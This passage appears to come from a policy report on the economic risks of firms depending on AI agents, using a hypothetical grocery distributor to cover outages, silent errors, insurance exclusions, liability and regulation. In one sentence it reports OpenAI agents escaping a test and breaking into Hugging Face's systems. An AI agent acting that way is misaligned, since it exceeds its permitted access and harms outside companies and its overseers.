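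According to research that Elliott and Jackson summarise, the 2011 earthquake in Japan reduced the country's growth by about 0.47 percentage points. Damage within the affected area accounted for less than 0.1 points of this total, which also includes the effect on firms elsewhere that lost suppliers or customers.

Most failures in a large economy do not spread like this, because good luck in one industry offsets bad luck in another. If 100 equal, unconnected industries each vary by 10% in a typical year, their total varies by only 1%. *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues, 2012) shows that shocks to single industries cause large swings in the whole economy only if some industries are much more important as suppliers than others, either directly or through their customers' customers. The number of links in the network does not determine whether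 this happens.

AI services could become that kind of supplier, since retailers, banks and freight companies can all use the same few models. A fault in one distributor's own software would have a smaller effect because, as Baqaee and Farhi note, firms within an industry can usually replace one another. The elasticity of 0.1 is plausible only if a failure affects most of an industry at once.

### An outage, a hidden error and a shutdown

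The distributor could lose money through its agents in three different ways. In a short outage, the agents stop working, everyone knows it, and the distributor loses at most $35 million in sales a week.

Undetected wrong decisions cost little per day but can go on for months. If the agents order 3% more fresh food than the shops can sell, and nobody notices for six months, the firm throws away food worth about $30 million at its selling prices. That is nearly as much as the loss from a week's outage, but it is harder to notice because no shelves are empty. The loss would also only partly show up in GDP, because extra sales at dairies and farms would offset the distributor's lost profit.

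A deliberate shutdown is the most expensive case. If managers no longer trust the agents and have no substitute, the firm faces the full 30 weeks of rehiring and about $520 million in lost sales. Managers may shut the agents down even when there is no real fault, if they suspect one and nobody can rule it out.

In June 2026 Anthropic had to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all customers to comply with a US government order that no foreign national should have access to them, according to its statement in Willison (2026). Users could not have foreseen the order. Fable had been available for three days and returned on 1 July, according to *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a report by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum for the insurance modelling firm CyberCube. Firms had hardly begun to rely on Fable, and Anthropic's other models kept working. A similar overnight shutdown of a model that firms had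 used for years would cost far more.

### Published loss scenarios

Most published estimates concern outages and attacks. In 2018 the London insurance market Lloyd's and the modelling firm AIR Worldwide estimated the cost if a leading American cloud provider failed for three to six days. PropertyCasualty360 (2018) gives the result as $15 billion, of which insurers would pay up to $3 billion. Verisk's *Failure of a top cloud service provider could cost US economy* gives a range of $11 billion to $19 billion, with up to $8.5 billion of the loss in manufacturing. The $15 billion is between 4% and 9% of what the US economy then produced in three to six days. The estimate is eight years old, and firms have since moved much more of their work to the cloud.

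A later scenario from Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, in which a cyberattack disrupts a major payments system, puts the global loss at $3.5 trillion over five years, measured as GDP below its expected path. PropertyCasualty360's *Cyberattack on major payment system could cause $3.5T loss, Lloyd's says* (2023) explains that this is a weighted average of three levels of severity, which range from $2.6 trillion to $16 trillion. Because the average is so close to the bottom of the range, the most severe case can have a weight of at most about 7%. A typical loss in this scenario is therefore nearer $2.6 trillion, but the $16 trillion figure is the better guide to how bad such an attack could be.

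Lloyd's (2024) also published a scenario in which a key industry suddenly collapses and the world economy stagnates, at a cost of $5.2 trillion over five years. Of these scenarios, it is the most similar to an industry switching off systems it cannot replace, though it does not involve AI.

The only AI-specific scenario here comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that AIUC put direct losses from a severe AI event at around $100 billion. Wider costs could reach trillions if insurers withdrew cover and businesses used less AI. Most of the loss would then come from people's reaction, as in a deliberate shutdown. AIUC benefits from large estimates because it sells this cover, and "trillions" is too vague to check.

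| Scenario | Estimated loss | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|
| US cloud provider fails for three to six days | $15 billion | Short outage |
| Attack on a major payments system | $3.5 trillion over five years | Outage with lasting effects |
| Sudden collapse of a key industry | $5.2 trillion over five years | Loosely comparable to a shutdown |
| Severe AI event | $100 billion direct, possibly trillions in all | Damage, then partial withdrawal of AI |

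None of the four gives a figure for what months of undetected wrong decisions would cost. Laux and colleagues include bad automated decisions among their six families of AI loss, along with the failure or withdrawal of a model, but give no total for any of the six. AI is new even to models of outage losses. CyberCube's *AI demands new approach to cyber underwriting* calls on catastrophe modelers to begin including firms' dependence on AI, so existing figures probably leave most of it out.

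### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurance spreads one firm's loss across many others without making the loss smaller. Insurance can still limit the damage to the economy. For example, a distributor that receives a payout can keep paying its drivers and suppliers while it recovers.

Many older insurance policies don't mention AI, even to exclude it. Insurers call this silent cover, and nobody knows what it will pay until a court decides. Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks in the 2010s, and they are responding to AI in the same way, by excluding the risk from ordinary policies and selling separate cover for parts of it.

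Three standard exclusions for generative AI took effect in the United States in January 2026. The two broadest let an insurer refuse claims for injuries or property damage that arise from generative AI, according to Jergler (2026), *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. One lawyer told Jergler that more and more insurers were filing with state regulators for permission to use these exclusions. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much wider exclusion, which also applies to policies that protect company directors. In an interview with Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, Erin Kenneally, whose company sells the evidence insurers would need to price the risk, argues that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it.

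*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked 55 AI threats against 26 insurance products and exclusions. Where insurers had taken a public position, they offered cover in 53% of cases, left the matter unclear in 27% and excluded it in 20%. These figures overstate how much cover companies have, because 14 of the 26 items were products designed for AI, which few companies have bought, and the researchers counted a threat as covered if the insurer's advertising named it. The AI products are also specialised. Munich Re, for example, insures against models that gradually become less accurate, and other companies insure against false statements by a chatbot.

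None of the products covers the combined losses if one model provider's failure hits many insurers' customers at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay between $80 million and $120 million in about 19 years out of 20, and can set its prices to cover that. If all the losses come from one shared model, it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average is $100 million a year in both cases, but few insurers could survive a $10 billion loss in one year.

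The distributor's insurance might also not cover its losses. Liability insurance pays for harm to other people, not for the firm's own lost sales. Cyber policies can cover lost sales when a system breaks down without an attack, and some did after the CrowdStrike outage. But agents that order too much milk have not broken down in the usual sense. Laux and colleagues note that a company whose AI harms only the company itself may have no cover.

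Underwriters do not seem very worried. In mid-2025, the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's market, collected 144 responses to a survey on AI losses. Those who assessed downtime from an AI malfunction rated it 3.4 out of 5 for plausibility and 2.9 for size, which the association classed as minor. Over a third of them expected a claim of about 15% of the policy limit, but a quarter thought it might reach the full limit. These were opinions, since hardly any claims existed, and as few as six people assessed some scenarios. Customers' losses could also exceed the policy limit, which caps only what the insurer pays.

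A list of scenarios published by the Lloyd's Market Association (2026) once included a power grid failure caused by AI, under event cancellation insurance. The association removed that entry but kept one in which an AI-assisted energy distribution system fails and businesses claim for the lost power, so the removal does not show that underwriters have ruled out such a failure.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) treats the exclusions as a healthy correction, because they end cover that insurers never meant to give and had not priced. But an insurer that excludes AI also stops collecting the claims data that would help it return to the market.

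### The case for small losses

Losses from outages so far have been tiny relative to the whole economy. CrowdStrike's faulty update cost large American companies about 0.02% of a year's US output. CyberCube estimated that the AWS failure of October 2025 affected nearly 70,000 organisations and would cost insurers between $38 million and $581 million (Asia Insurance Post, *Insurance loss estimated for outage at AWS*, 2025). If insurers paid a fifth of the total loss, as in the 2018 cloud scenario, even the upper figure would mean a total of about $3 billion, which is less than the amount by which statisticians routinely revise GDP.

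These figures may also overstate the lasting damage, because much of the business comes back. Someone who cannot pay for a refrigerator on Thursday buys it on Saturday, and an airline carries many of its stranded passengers a day late. Firms also improvise by taking cash or ordering by cruder methods. Computers are still there after a crash, unlike factories after an earthquake. Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* mentions the related argument that people can usually reverse the effects of a cyber incident, which limits the size of the loss.

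The same article describes a spring 2025 talk in which specialists from Guy Carpenter, a firm that arranges insurance for insurers, argued that AI was not yet a single point of failure. They said too few organisations used it widely and too little of their revenue depended on it. Two modelling firms, including CyberCube, agreed. This was a reasonable view given the evidence at the time. By 2026, CyberCube listed the outage of a major AI model among its catastrophe scenarios, as a new version of a familiar risk.

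Producers can make up postponed sales only if they have spare capacity. A factory that can run 10% above its normal rate needs 50 working days to make up for five lost ones. If it loses 60 days, it needs 600, and most customers will not wait that long. Some sales, such as restaurant meals and hotel nights, never return. Many firms would also run out of cash to pay wages long before day 60, and suppliers that went bankrupt would not resume deliveries once the software was working again.

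In most past outages, firms still had people who knew the work, and their customers could turn to rivals. If the AI agents at every distributor in a country failed at once, there might be no such people and no working rival.

When errors go unnoticed, customers don't postpone purchases, so later sales can't make up the loss. If AI systems made decisions that wasted 1% of a $30 trillion economy's output for a year, the loss would be $300 billion. That is 20 times the $15 billion upper estimate for a technology provider's outage in November 2025, cited in Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*.

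## Who is answerable, and what the rules require

A five-day failure at the grocery distributor might cost the firm $50 million and its shops and their customers another $150 million. If insurers exclude most of these losses, contracts and courts determine who bears them. A firm that expects to pay for the losses from empty shelves has a reason to keep more planners on staff long before a failure.

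### Who would pay for the empty shops

An AI agent usually reaches a firm through several companies. A developer trains the model, a software supplier adapts it to a task such as ordering food, and the firm uses it. Reed and colleagues explain that each knows something the others need. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not what customers will use it for. The supplier adapts the model to the setting where harm occurs, but often has less technical skill than the developer. The firm knows its own business best but may never hear of weaknesses the other two found.

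Suppose a flaw in the model caused the distributor's milk order. The shops would claim against the distributor, which had promised them deliveries. The distributor would claim against its software supplier, but software contracts commonly cap damages, often at about a year's fees. Here that is $5 million, a tenth of the distributor's own loss. The distributor would therefore have to cover most of the shops' claims itself. It earns about $40 million a year and might go bankrupt before it had paid them. Shoppers have no contract with any of these companies, and British and American courts rarely award damages for negligence that causes only financial loss.

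The distributor might also owe the dairies for the milk. Reed and colleagues cite a United Nations model law on automated contracts, which countries may adopt. It holds the user to the system's transactions unless the other side knew, or should have realised, that the system was not acting as intended. A dairy manager who saw an order for ten times the usual amount should probably have telephoned to check it. If the dairy's own agent accepted the order within a second, it is less clear who should have realised that something was wrong.

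Responsibility for a machine's failure generally depends on whether the owner could have foreseen the risk and what precautions the owner took. Reed and colleagues cite an argument that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless people can explain how the system works, so opacity could become an excuse. That excuse is weak in this scenario because the distributor, though it could not have predicted the milk order, could easily have predicted that its agents would fail at some point and that 40 planners could supply only a tenth of the shops. A court could hold the distributor responsible for having no fallback without learning why the agents failed. Since January 2026, companies that develop, modify or use AI cannot defend themselves in California by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

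The extent of developers' liability is still unsettled. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Anthropic warned in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". OpenAI faces a class action because its agents escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was running those agents itself, so the outcome may not help a customer who bought an agent that made a bad decision. American lawsuits related to generative AI rose nearly elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to a finding cited in American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

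The distributor's directors would rarely have to pay personally. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, makes directors liable for poor oversight only if they acted in bad faith, for example by making no real effort to monitor a central risk. In 2019 its Supreme Court let a shareholder of the ice cream maker Blue Bell sue on that ground. Contaminated ice cream had killed three people, and the board had no system for monitoring food safety. A board that reviewed the costs of its AI agents every month but never asked how long the firm could manage without the agents might face a similar suit.

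Many countries have no agency that checks whether a grocery distributor can keep delivering, so there may be no regulator answerable for the shops. The European Union's directive on critical entities, however, covers large food distributors. Member states had until July 2026 to identify critical companies, which must then assess their risks and take measures to keep their services going.

### Diffusion of responsibility

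Critch and Russell sort large-scale AI harms by who is accountable for them. They use the term "diffusion of responsibility" for cases where no single group is primarily accountable for creating or using the technology. They compare this to a tragedy of the commons, in which many people ruin a shared resource although each takes only a little.

The milk failure does not really belong in this category. Several companies contributed to it, but the distributor chose the agents, dismissed the planners and let the shops hold only two days of stock. The strawberry price spiral is a better example, because two firms' agents drove up the price by following individually sensible rules. Another is a month in which 20 distributors all need planners at once. Each distributor had some reason to think it could hire from its rivals, and none could have prevented the shortage alone.

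Reed and colleagues would keep the firm that uses the AI primarily responsible, but give developers and suppliers a share of the responsibility based on what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. This would help in the milk case, because the developer would have a stronger reason to tell customers about known weaknesses. It would help less in the strawberry case, where each company knew only its own agent's rule.

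Critch and Russell think harms of this kind need a regulator. They compare algorithms to food containing traces of lead, which harms people too slowly for any one of them to notice. The US Food and Drug Administration prevents this with tests and a requirement that shops keep legible records, and in 2023 the United States had no comparable body for algorithms. Record-keeping would work well for algorithms too, since an investigator with both firms' records could find the strawberry spiral in an afternoon. Testing is harder to copy because neither strawberry agent would fail a test if tested alone, whereas a laboratory can find lead in a single sample of food.

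### What large companies disclose

Most of these arrangements assume that companies recognise the AI risks they run. Saeri and colleagues, most of them at the research group MIT FutureTech, examined whether 200 of the world's largest listed companies publicly acknowledge these risks. They took the 100 largest by market value on 15 December 2025 and another 100 at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000.

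The researchers searched the companies' websites, screened nearly 14,000 results and kept 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model then classified each passage about AI by which of 24 risks, if any, it acknowledged, and people reviewed every classification. A company that recognised a risk counted as acknowledging it, even if it described no response. The researchers also invited corrections from 178 of the companies, and 16 replied.

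Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62% acknowledged none, plus or minus about eight percentage points. Companies most often mentioned discrimination, cyberattacks and weapons, and fraud. They mentioned the risks closest to this scenario much less often. Among the 100 largest, 19 acknowledged that AI decisions can be hard to understand, six mentioned overreliance, and one mentioned the risks of many agents interacting, which include cascades. None acknowledged that competition can push developers or states to neglect safety. None of the 24 risks concerns how long recovery takes.

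Saeri and colleagues compared these results with the judgements of 272 AI risk experts. The experts ranked competitive pressure among the most severe risks up to 2030, and they held companies that deploy AI more responsible for multi-agent risks than for any other risk. Across all the risks, Saeri and colleagues found no correlation between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how many companies acknowledged it. Experts who study AI risk may overrate it, but that would not explain the lack of correlation.

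A company may prepare for AI failures without saying so publicly. A bank, for example, may rehearse for one every month and tell only its supervisor. The study offers some evidence of this: 71 of the 100 largest companies reported some measure against AI risks, but only 68 acknowledged a specific risk, so at least three were acting on risks they had not named. A company can also acknowledge a risk and do nothing about it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from public documents which companies are prepared. The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed on a stock exchange, and it covers what companies had published by early 2026.

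### Rules in Europe and Britain

The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The developer must design such a system so that people can understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, override it and stop it safely. The operator must assign people with the necessary training and authority to oversee the system. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 or later, as Saeri and colleagues note.

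Even then, the duties may not cover the systems that matter most here. The Act's preamble describes a safety component as something that protects infrastructure or people but is not necessary for the infrastructure to function. An AI system that monitors water pressure fits that description, but an agent that balances a power grid might not, because the grid cannot run without it. Payments and food distribution are not on the Act's list.

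The EU's law on financial firms' digital resilience, DORA, is closer to the scenario and has applied since 17 January 2025. It covers AI in the same way as other technology, so nobody has to prove that a system is opaque before the rules apply. It makes a bank's board ultimately responsible for technology risk and requires the bank to plan how it would leave any supplier that supports an essential function. European supervisors can also inspect the most important suppliers directly. Their first list of these suppliers, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

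Britain has a similar regime for critical third parties, outside suppliers that regulators supervise because the failure of one would harm many firms at once. The rules took effect on 1 January 2025 and require these suppliers to test how they would cope with severe disruption and to report serious incidents. But the rules bind only suppliers that the Treasury designates, and in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that it had not yet designated any. Both regimes cover only finance, so a model provider that every British grocery distributor relied on would not qualify unless financial firms relied on it too.

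### Rules in the United States

On 17 April 2026, American regulators replaced their guidance on how banks should manage the risks of mathematical models. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, says the new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers an old credit-scoring formula but not an AI agent that moves customers' money. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks must still manage these systems under the general expectations that apply to everything they do. Better Markets (2026), which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wants the regulators to reverse the exclusion. That would achieve little by itself, because the guidance is not enforceable and supervisors will not criticise a bank for ignoring it. The regulators said in April that they would ask for comments on banks' use of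 AI agents.

In September, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to regulate AI immediately, warning of dangers to the financial system and critical infrastructure. They asked for federal oversight of safety testing and a government-led response to incidents, with published findings, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026). Pape (2026) contrasts this demand with the bank regulators' decision to exclude AI agents from their guidance in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

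Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly protects people's freedom to use computers and AI, but it also covers critical infrastructure that AI controls wholly or partly. The operator must write a reasonable risk management policy that considers recognised standards, but can write it after deploying the system. The Act does not require a fallback, so an operator could comply even if nobody were able to run its water plant by hand.

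Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours. Both laws apply to developers, not to the firms that use their models. California's definition of a critical safety incident focuses on deaths, injuries, stolen models, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers, so an AI failure that left shop shelves empty for two days would not normally count.

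The federal government has relied on promises from companies. In late September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, outside audits and review by an independent board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. In December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

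The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That would address an incident like the one at Hugging Face, but the distributor's agents had permission to use every system they accessed. An auditor could confirm this without preventing the shops from getting too much milk.

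### Reports that arrive after the failure

Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, about a hundredth of the time that New York will allow for a report. The distributor's failure is slower. Its planner noticed the problem at hour 20, the shops ran out of fresh food at hour 48, and deliveries were normal again at hour 96. None of the rules below would apply to this failure, but comparing their deadlines with its timeline shows that most would be too long to help the shops.

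| Deadline | Latest time for the first report |
|---|---|
| DORA: 24 hours after noticing at most | Hour 44 |
| AI Act, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure: two days | Hour 68 |
| New York: 72 hours | Hour 92 |
| California: 15 days | Hour 380 |

Only DORA's deadline falls before the shelves are empty at hour 48, and a regulator who learned of the problem at hour 44 could do little in the four hours left.

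Reports can still protect other firms. If 20 distributors install the same faulty update over several weeks, a warning from the first could protect most of the others, and a 72-hour reporting deadline is much better for this than a 15-day one. Reports are also quick enough for faults that nobody notices for months, such as agents that order 3% too much food. But warnings have to reach the people who need them. Saeri and colleagues note that California's reports are not public, and that the United States has not yet implemented a 2022 law requiring companies in 16 critical infrastructure sectors to report cyber incidents to a federal agency.

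Collected reports would also let regulators estimate *β*, the share of failures that come from a shared component, and use it to estimate how often to expect joint failures. If five payment firms reported 200 serious AI failures and 20 came from a model they all used, *β* would be about 10%.

### A right to stop the system

A legal power to stop an AI system is easier to write into law than to use without causing harm. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, and DORA lets national supervisors, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend their use of a critical supplier. If 20 distributors can each supply only a tenth of their shops without their AI agents, a regulator who orders all of them to stop using the agents causes the shortage that the order was meant to prevent.

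The power would then also be a much weaker threat in any dispute, because companies would know that an official could hardly repeat the June 2026 order against Anthropic's newest models once firms had relied on them for five years.

A stop requirement would be more useful if it specified how much of the service must continue. In the milk failure, the planners would have had to handle 63% of normal deliveries from hour 20 to avoid a shortage. That would take 252 planners, 212 more than the firm has, at a cost of about $12.7 million a year. A simple backup program might do the same work for less. The distributor could also stop only part of the system, for instance by blocking unusual milk orders while the agents continue to order everything else. This works only if the engineers already know which part is at fault.

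Knight Capital had no rule for when to stop or who could give the order, and even a firm that can stop only briefly benefits from setting one in advance.

### Whether the public would rescue a supplier

If a model provider ran out of money and its customers could not replace it in time, a government would be under great pressure to bail it out. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" could help finance the company's data centres, then withdrew the remark. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI at the time, replied that there would be no bailout, because the country had at least five major developers and the others would replace any that failed.

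Sacks's argument holds if customers can switch providers quickly. But the Pentagon needed seven months to replace Claude, and the old service was still running for most of that time. A government that had refused to rescue a provider might change its mind when it learned how many hospitals and freight companies would need as long to switch.

The expectation of a government rescue does harm even if no rescue happens. Suppose a provider has borrowed $100 billion, and lenders see a 5% chance each year that it will default and cost them 60% of their money. They will want about three percentage points of extra interest, or $3 billion a year, to cover this risk. If they are sure the government would repay them, they will not ask for the extra interest. The provider then saves $3 billion a year because it is hard to replace, which gives it a reason to stay that way.

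A government can keep a service running without protecting the company's owners. When the British energy supplier Bulb became insolvent in November 2021 with more than 1.5 million customers, public money kept it operating under an administrator until a rival took over its customers about a year later. Something similar should be possible for an AI provider, because a trained model survives bankruptcy and needs only computers, electricity and engineers to run. This approach would work best if the law made the owners and lenders take their losses first. Public money would not help if the model were defective, because it cannot quickly make a faulty system reliable.

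### Arguments over binding rules

The main argument for binding rules is that the distributor bears only a quarter of the loss, so it may refuse to spend $12.7 million a year on extra planners even when the public would gain from them. A rule that applied to every distributor would also remove the competitive pressure behind the production web, because no firm could undercut the others by dismissing its planners. Better Markets argues that legislators should settle liability before these systems become entrenched, because a crisis would lead to hasty overregulation.

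Even a duty to disclose can change what companies do. Saeri and colleagues cite a study of British companies that had to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, which then fell by about 8% relative to those of similar European companies. Readiness for an AI failure is harder to measure than emissions, so making companies disclose it might have a smaller effect.

Opponents argue that existing law is usually enough. The American Fintech Council (AFC), an industry group, would keep the present rules when AI delivers an existing financial product and write new ones only for new products. This is sensible for questions such as whether a loan is fair to the borrower. It is a poor test for dependence on AI, because a product such as the distributor's strawberries can stay exactly the same while the company loses its ability to supply it without AI.

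Rules can also delay systems that are safer than those they replace. In 2024, 15 Republican attorneys general urged the US Treasury to avoid heavy-handed regulation that might stifle uses such as better fraud detection, according to Orrick's *State AGs submit response to Treasury RFI on using AI in finance* (2024). If 20 distributors each had a serious failure every five years with their old software but every ten years with AI agents, a rule that delayed the agents by a year would cause two extra failures on average. At $200 million each, those failures would cost more than the extra planners at all 20 firms. The argument is strongest when failures are independent. If all the agents shared a model, all 20 distributors could fail together once in ten years at the same average rate, leaving no rival to supply the shops.

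The most practical objection is that rules can produce paperwork without giving anyone the capacity to act. A distributor could fill in every form without adding to its 40 planners. This criticism applies to Montana's policy requirement and to the Hiroshima AI Process, an international reporting framework that the G7 countries started. Saeri and colleagues found that a company could complete even the 2026 version of the framework without naming a single AI risk it faces.

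Supervisors also need the staff and authority to use what they learn. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026) reports that bank regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks. Yet recent American policies make it harder for bank examiners to issue formal criticism. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked the regulators to scrap those policies because they could obstruct AI oversight, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. An examiner may find that a bank cannot process payments without its AI agents, but can do little about it if the bank is free to ignore the finding.

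## Planning for failure before it happens

A firm can find out whether it can work without its AI agents by making a contingency plan and testing it, without waiting for an examiner. The grocery distributor's plan would have seven steps: list the services that rely on AI, rank them by how soon their loss would hurt, set the longest interruption the company can tolerate, build a fallback, rehearse it, decide who may stop the agents, and plan how to restore normal service.

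*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) sets out a framework for British financial firms that covers most of these steps. It distinguishes most AI rules, which concern whether a system is safe, fair and well documented, from operational resilience rules, which concern whether a service can continue when a system fails. A bank could satisfy the AI rules with an accurate and fair lending model, yet have no other way to approve a loan when the model's supplier has an outage.

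### Listing and ranking the services

The list is hard to make because, as Shelby notes, AI often arrives inside a purchased product, or a small team connects it to a workflow without telling whoever keeps the firm's records. The distributor knows about its ordering agents, but it may not know that a model in its telephone system decides which calls from dairies reach a person. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 68% of respondents could not clearly tell AI agents' actions from people's. Some authorities have started to examine the use of AI themselves. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York audited its utilities' use of AI and saw a risk in their "growing dependency".

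To rank the services, Shelby considers how much each one matters and how easily the firm could continue it without the AI system. This gives four tiers:

- Tier 1: the service matters a great deal and the firm has no substitute for the AI.
- Tier 2: the service matters a great deal, but the firm could switch to another system or a reduced manual service.
- Tier 3: the service matters little and the firm has no substitute.
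- Tier 4: the service matters little and a substitute is available.

The tiers leave out how soon the harm begins. With that added, the distributor's ranking might look like this:

| Service | Harm begins after | Without the AI system | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-store temperature | 4 hours | Ordinary thermostats take over | 2 |
| Ordering and routing | 2 days | 40 planners supply a tenth of the shops | 1 |
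| Pricing | 2 weeks | Another company's software is ready | 4 |
| Forecasts for new products | 3 months | Nobody can make them | 3 |

In an emergency, staff should check the cold store first, because the food there spoils within hours. But the firm should spend most of its preparation money on ordering, because it has almost no substitute there, even though it would have more time to respond to a failure.

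A service can move up a tier without any change to the software. Shelby describes a bank whose AI assistant answers customers' questions, with a staffed contact centre behind it. The assistant moves up from Tier 2 if the bank shrinks the contact centre to save money. In another example, a bank replaces its fixed rules for spotting suspicious payments with a machine-learning model. The bank could have kept the model out of Tier 1 by continuing to update the old rules. Shelby would also rank each supplier as a whole, since a model that supports five minor services may be critical even if none of those services is.

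### How long an interruption, and how many errors

British financial regulators already require firms to set an impact tolerance for each important service, which is the longest disruption they could accept. The distributor's tolerance for fresh food deliveries is two days, because the shops' stock lasts that long.

A time limit does not catch a silent failure. In Shelby's example, a bank starts serving a new kind of customer, and its lending model scores every application on time but less and less accurately. He therefore wants firms to decide in advance how many errors count as a failure and to test the system on cases with known answers.

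Suppose the distributor gives its agents 100 invented orders every hour. The agents normally get one wrong on average, and the firm treats seven or more errors in an hour as a failure. Chance alone will cause a false alarm about once in 19 months. If the error rate jumps to 10%, the test has an 88% chance of raising the alarm in the first hour. If the rate rises only to 3%, the alarm will take about 32 hours on average, though adding up the results over a day would catch the problem sooner.

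The invented orders also have to pass through the same warehouse records as real ones, or the test will miss a fault like the one that turned cartons of milk into cases. Shelby acknowledges that monitoring is considerably harder when a firm rents a model that the supplier can change without notice. The distributor can still run its invented orders through a rented model, because it needs only the model's answers, but it may not learn of an update until errors begin.

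### A fallback that exists only on paper

The distributor's plan might be for planners to order by hand if the agents fail. Shelby argues that a written plan "is not a control" unless the firm also pays for the means to carry it out. He counts people as a safeguard only if they are on staff, can still do the work without AI and practise it often enough. Otherwise he calls the fallback fictional and puts the service in Tier 1, regardless of what the firm has recorded. By this standard, the distributor has a fallback for only 100 of its 1,000 shops.

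Shelby gives no data for this claim, but the endoscopists' detection rate fell after 12 weeks of using AI, which is some evidence for the part about practice. How much practice people need is uncertain. In Park and colleagues' model, people who worked without AI one day in five were still too unskilled to cope.

Suppose the distributor considers adding 60 planners to its 40. They would cost $4.8 million a year, with $3.6 million going to pay and $1.2 million to training and the food wasted in practice. With 100 planners, the firm could supply a quarter of its shops by hand. This would not prevent a shortage, but in a stoppage of several weeks it might save the firm $30 million in lost profit, spoiled food and penalties, and shops, shoppers and suppliers another $90 million.

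| Yearly risk of a stoppage | Firm's average gain per year | Everyone's average gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −$4.2 million | −$2.4 million |
| 4% | −$3.6 million | 0 |
| 10% | −$1.8 million | $7.2 million |
| 16% | 0 | $14.4 million |
| 20% | $1.2 million | $19.2 million |

Hiring the planners benefits the firm only if the yearly risk of a stoppage exceeds 16%, or about one every six years, but it benefits society if the risk exceeds 4%, or one every 25 years. If the risk is between 4% and 16%, even a careful and well-informed firm will not hire them.

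Firms may also prepare too little when preparation would save them money. Nobody knows the true risk, and a few years without a stoppage are only weak evidence that it is low. Five such years have a 42% chance of occurring if the yearly risk is 16%, and an 82% chance if it is 4%. Managers may also have little reason to prepare because they change jobs. At a yearly risk of 20%, the planners are a good investment for the firm, but a manager who hires them and leaves after three years has an even chance of never seeing a stoppage, in which case the accounts for those years will show only what the planners cost.

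### What could close the gap

Making the firm pay for other people's losses would lower the yearly risk at which the planners become worth hiring. If it had to pay half of those losses, that threshold would be 6.4%. Liability would have less effect on a firm that would go bankrupt before paying in full.

The distributor's customers could also pay for the fallback. At a yearly risk of 10%, the planners cost the distributor $1.8 million a year more than they save it, or $1,800 for each of the 1,000 shops it supplies. They save everyone else an average of $9,000 a year per shop. Even if half of that went to shoppers and suppliers, the shops would be better off paying the $1,800. But they would need to know that the planners existed and could do the work, which they might learn by watching a rehearsal.

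A cheaper fallback might need no outside help. Suppose the simple program that repeats each shop's deliveries from the last normal week costs $500,000 a year to maintain and test, and would save the distributor $15 million in a stoppage. The program is worth the money if the chance of a stoppage in a given year is above about 3.3%. The distributor should probably build it before hiring anybody.

Twenty distributors could each pay $480,000 a year to share a reserve of 120 planners, enough to send 60 to each of two firms at once. Joining would be worth the price for any firm with a yearly risk of failure above 1.6%. The arrangement works very well for failures that happen one at a time, but if a shared model failed at all 20 firms at once, each would get only six planners.

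Jackson argues that firms and countries have a selfish reason to prepare, because the long-run winner will be whoever gains the most from AI after paying for its accidents. A firm that adopts AI later but manages the risks better could overtake an early adopter. This is plausible where accidents are frequent or preparation is cheap. The simple program and the shared reserve could give the distributor this advantage even at fairly low risks. Hiring the 60 planners would do so only if the yearly risk were above 16% or if shops preferred a supplier that could prove it was prepared. Otherwise, a rival without the extra planners would usually be more profitable.

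### Rehearsing, stopping and restoring

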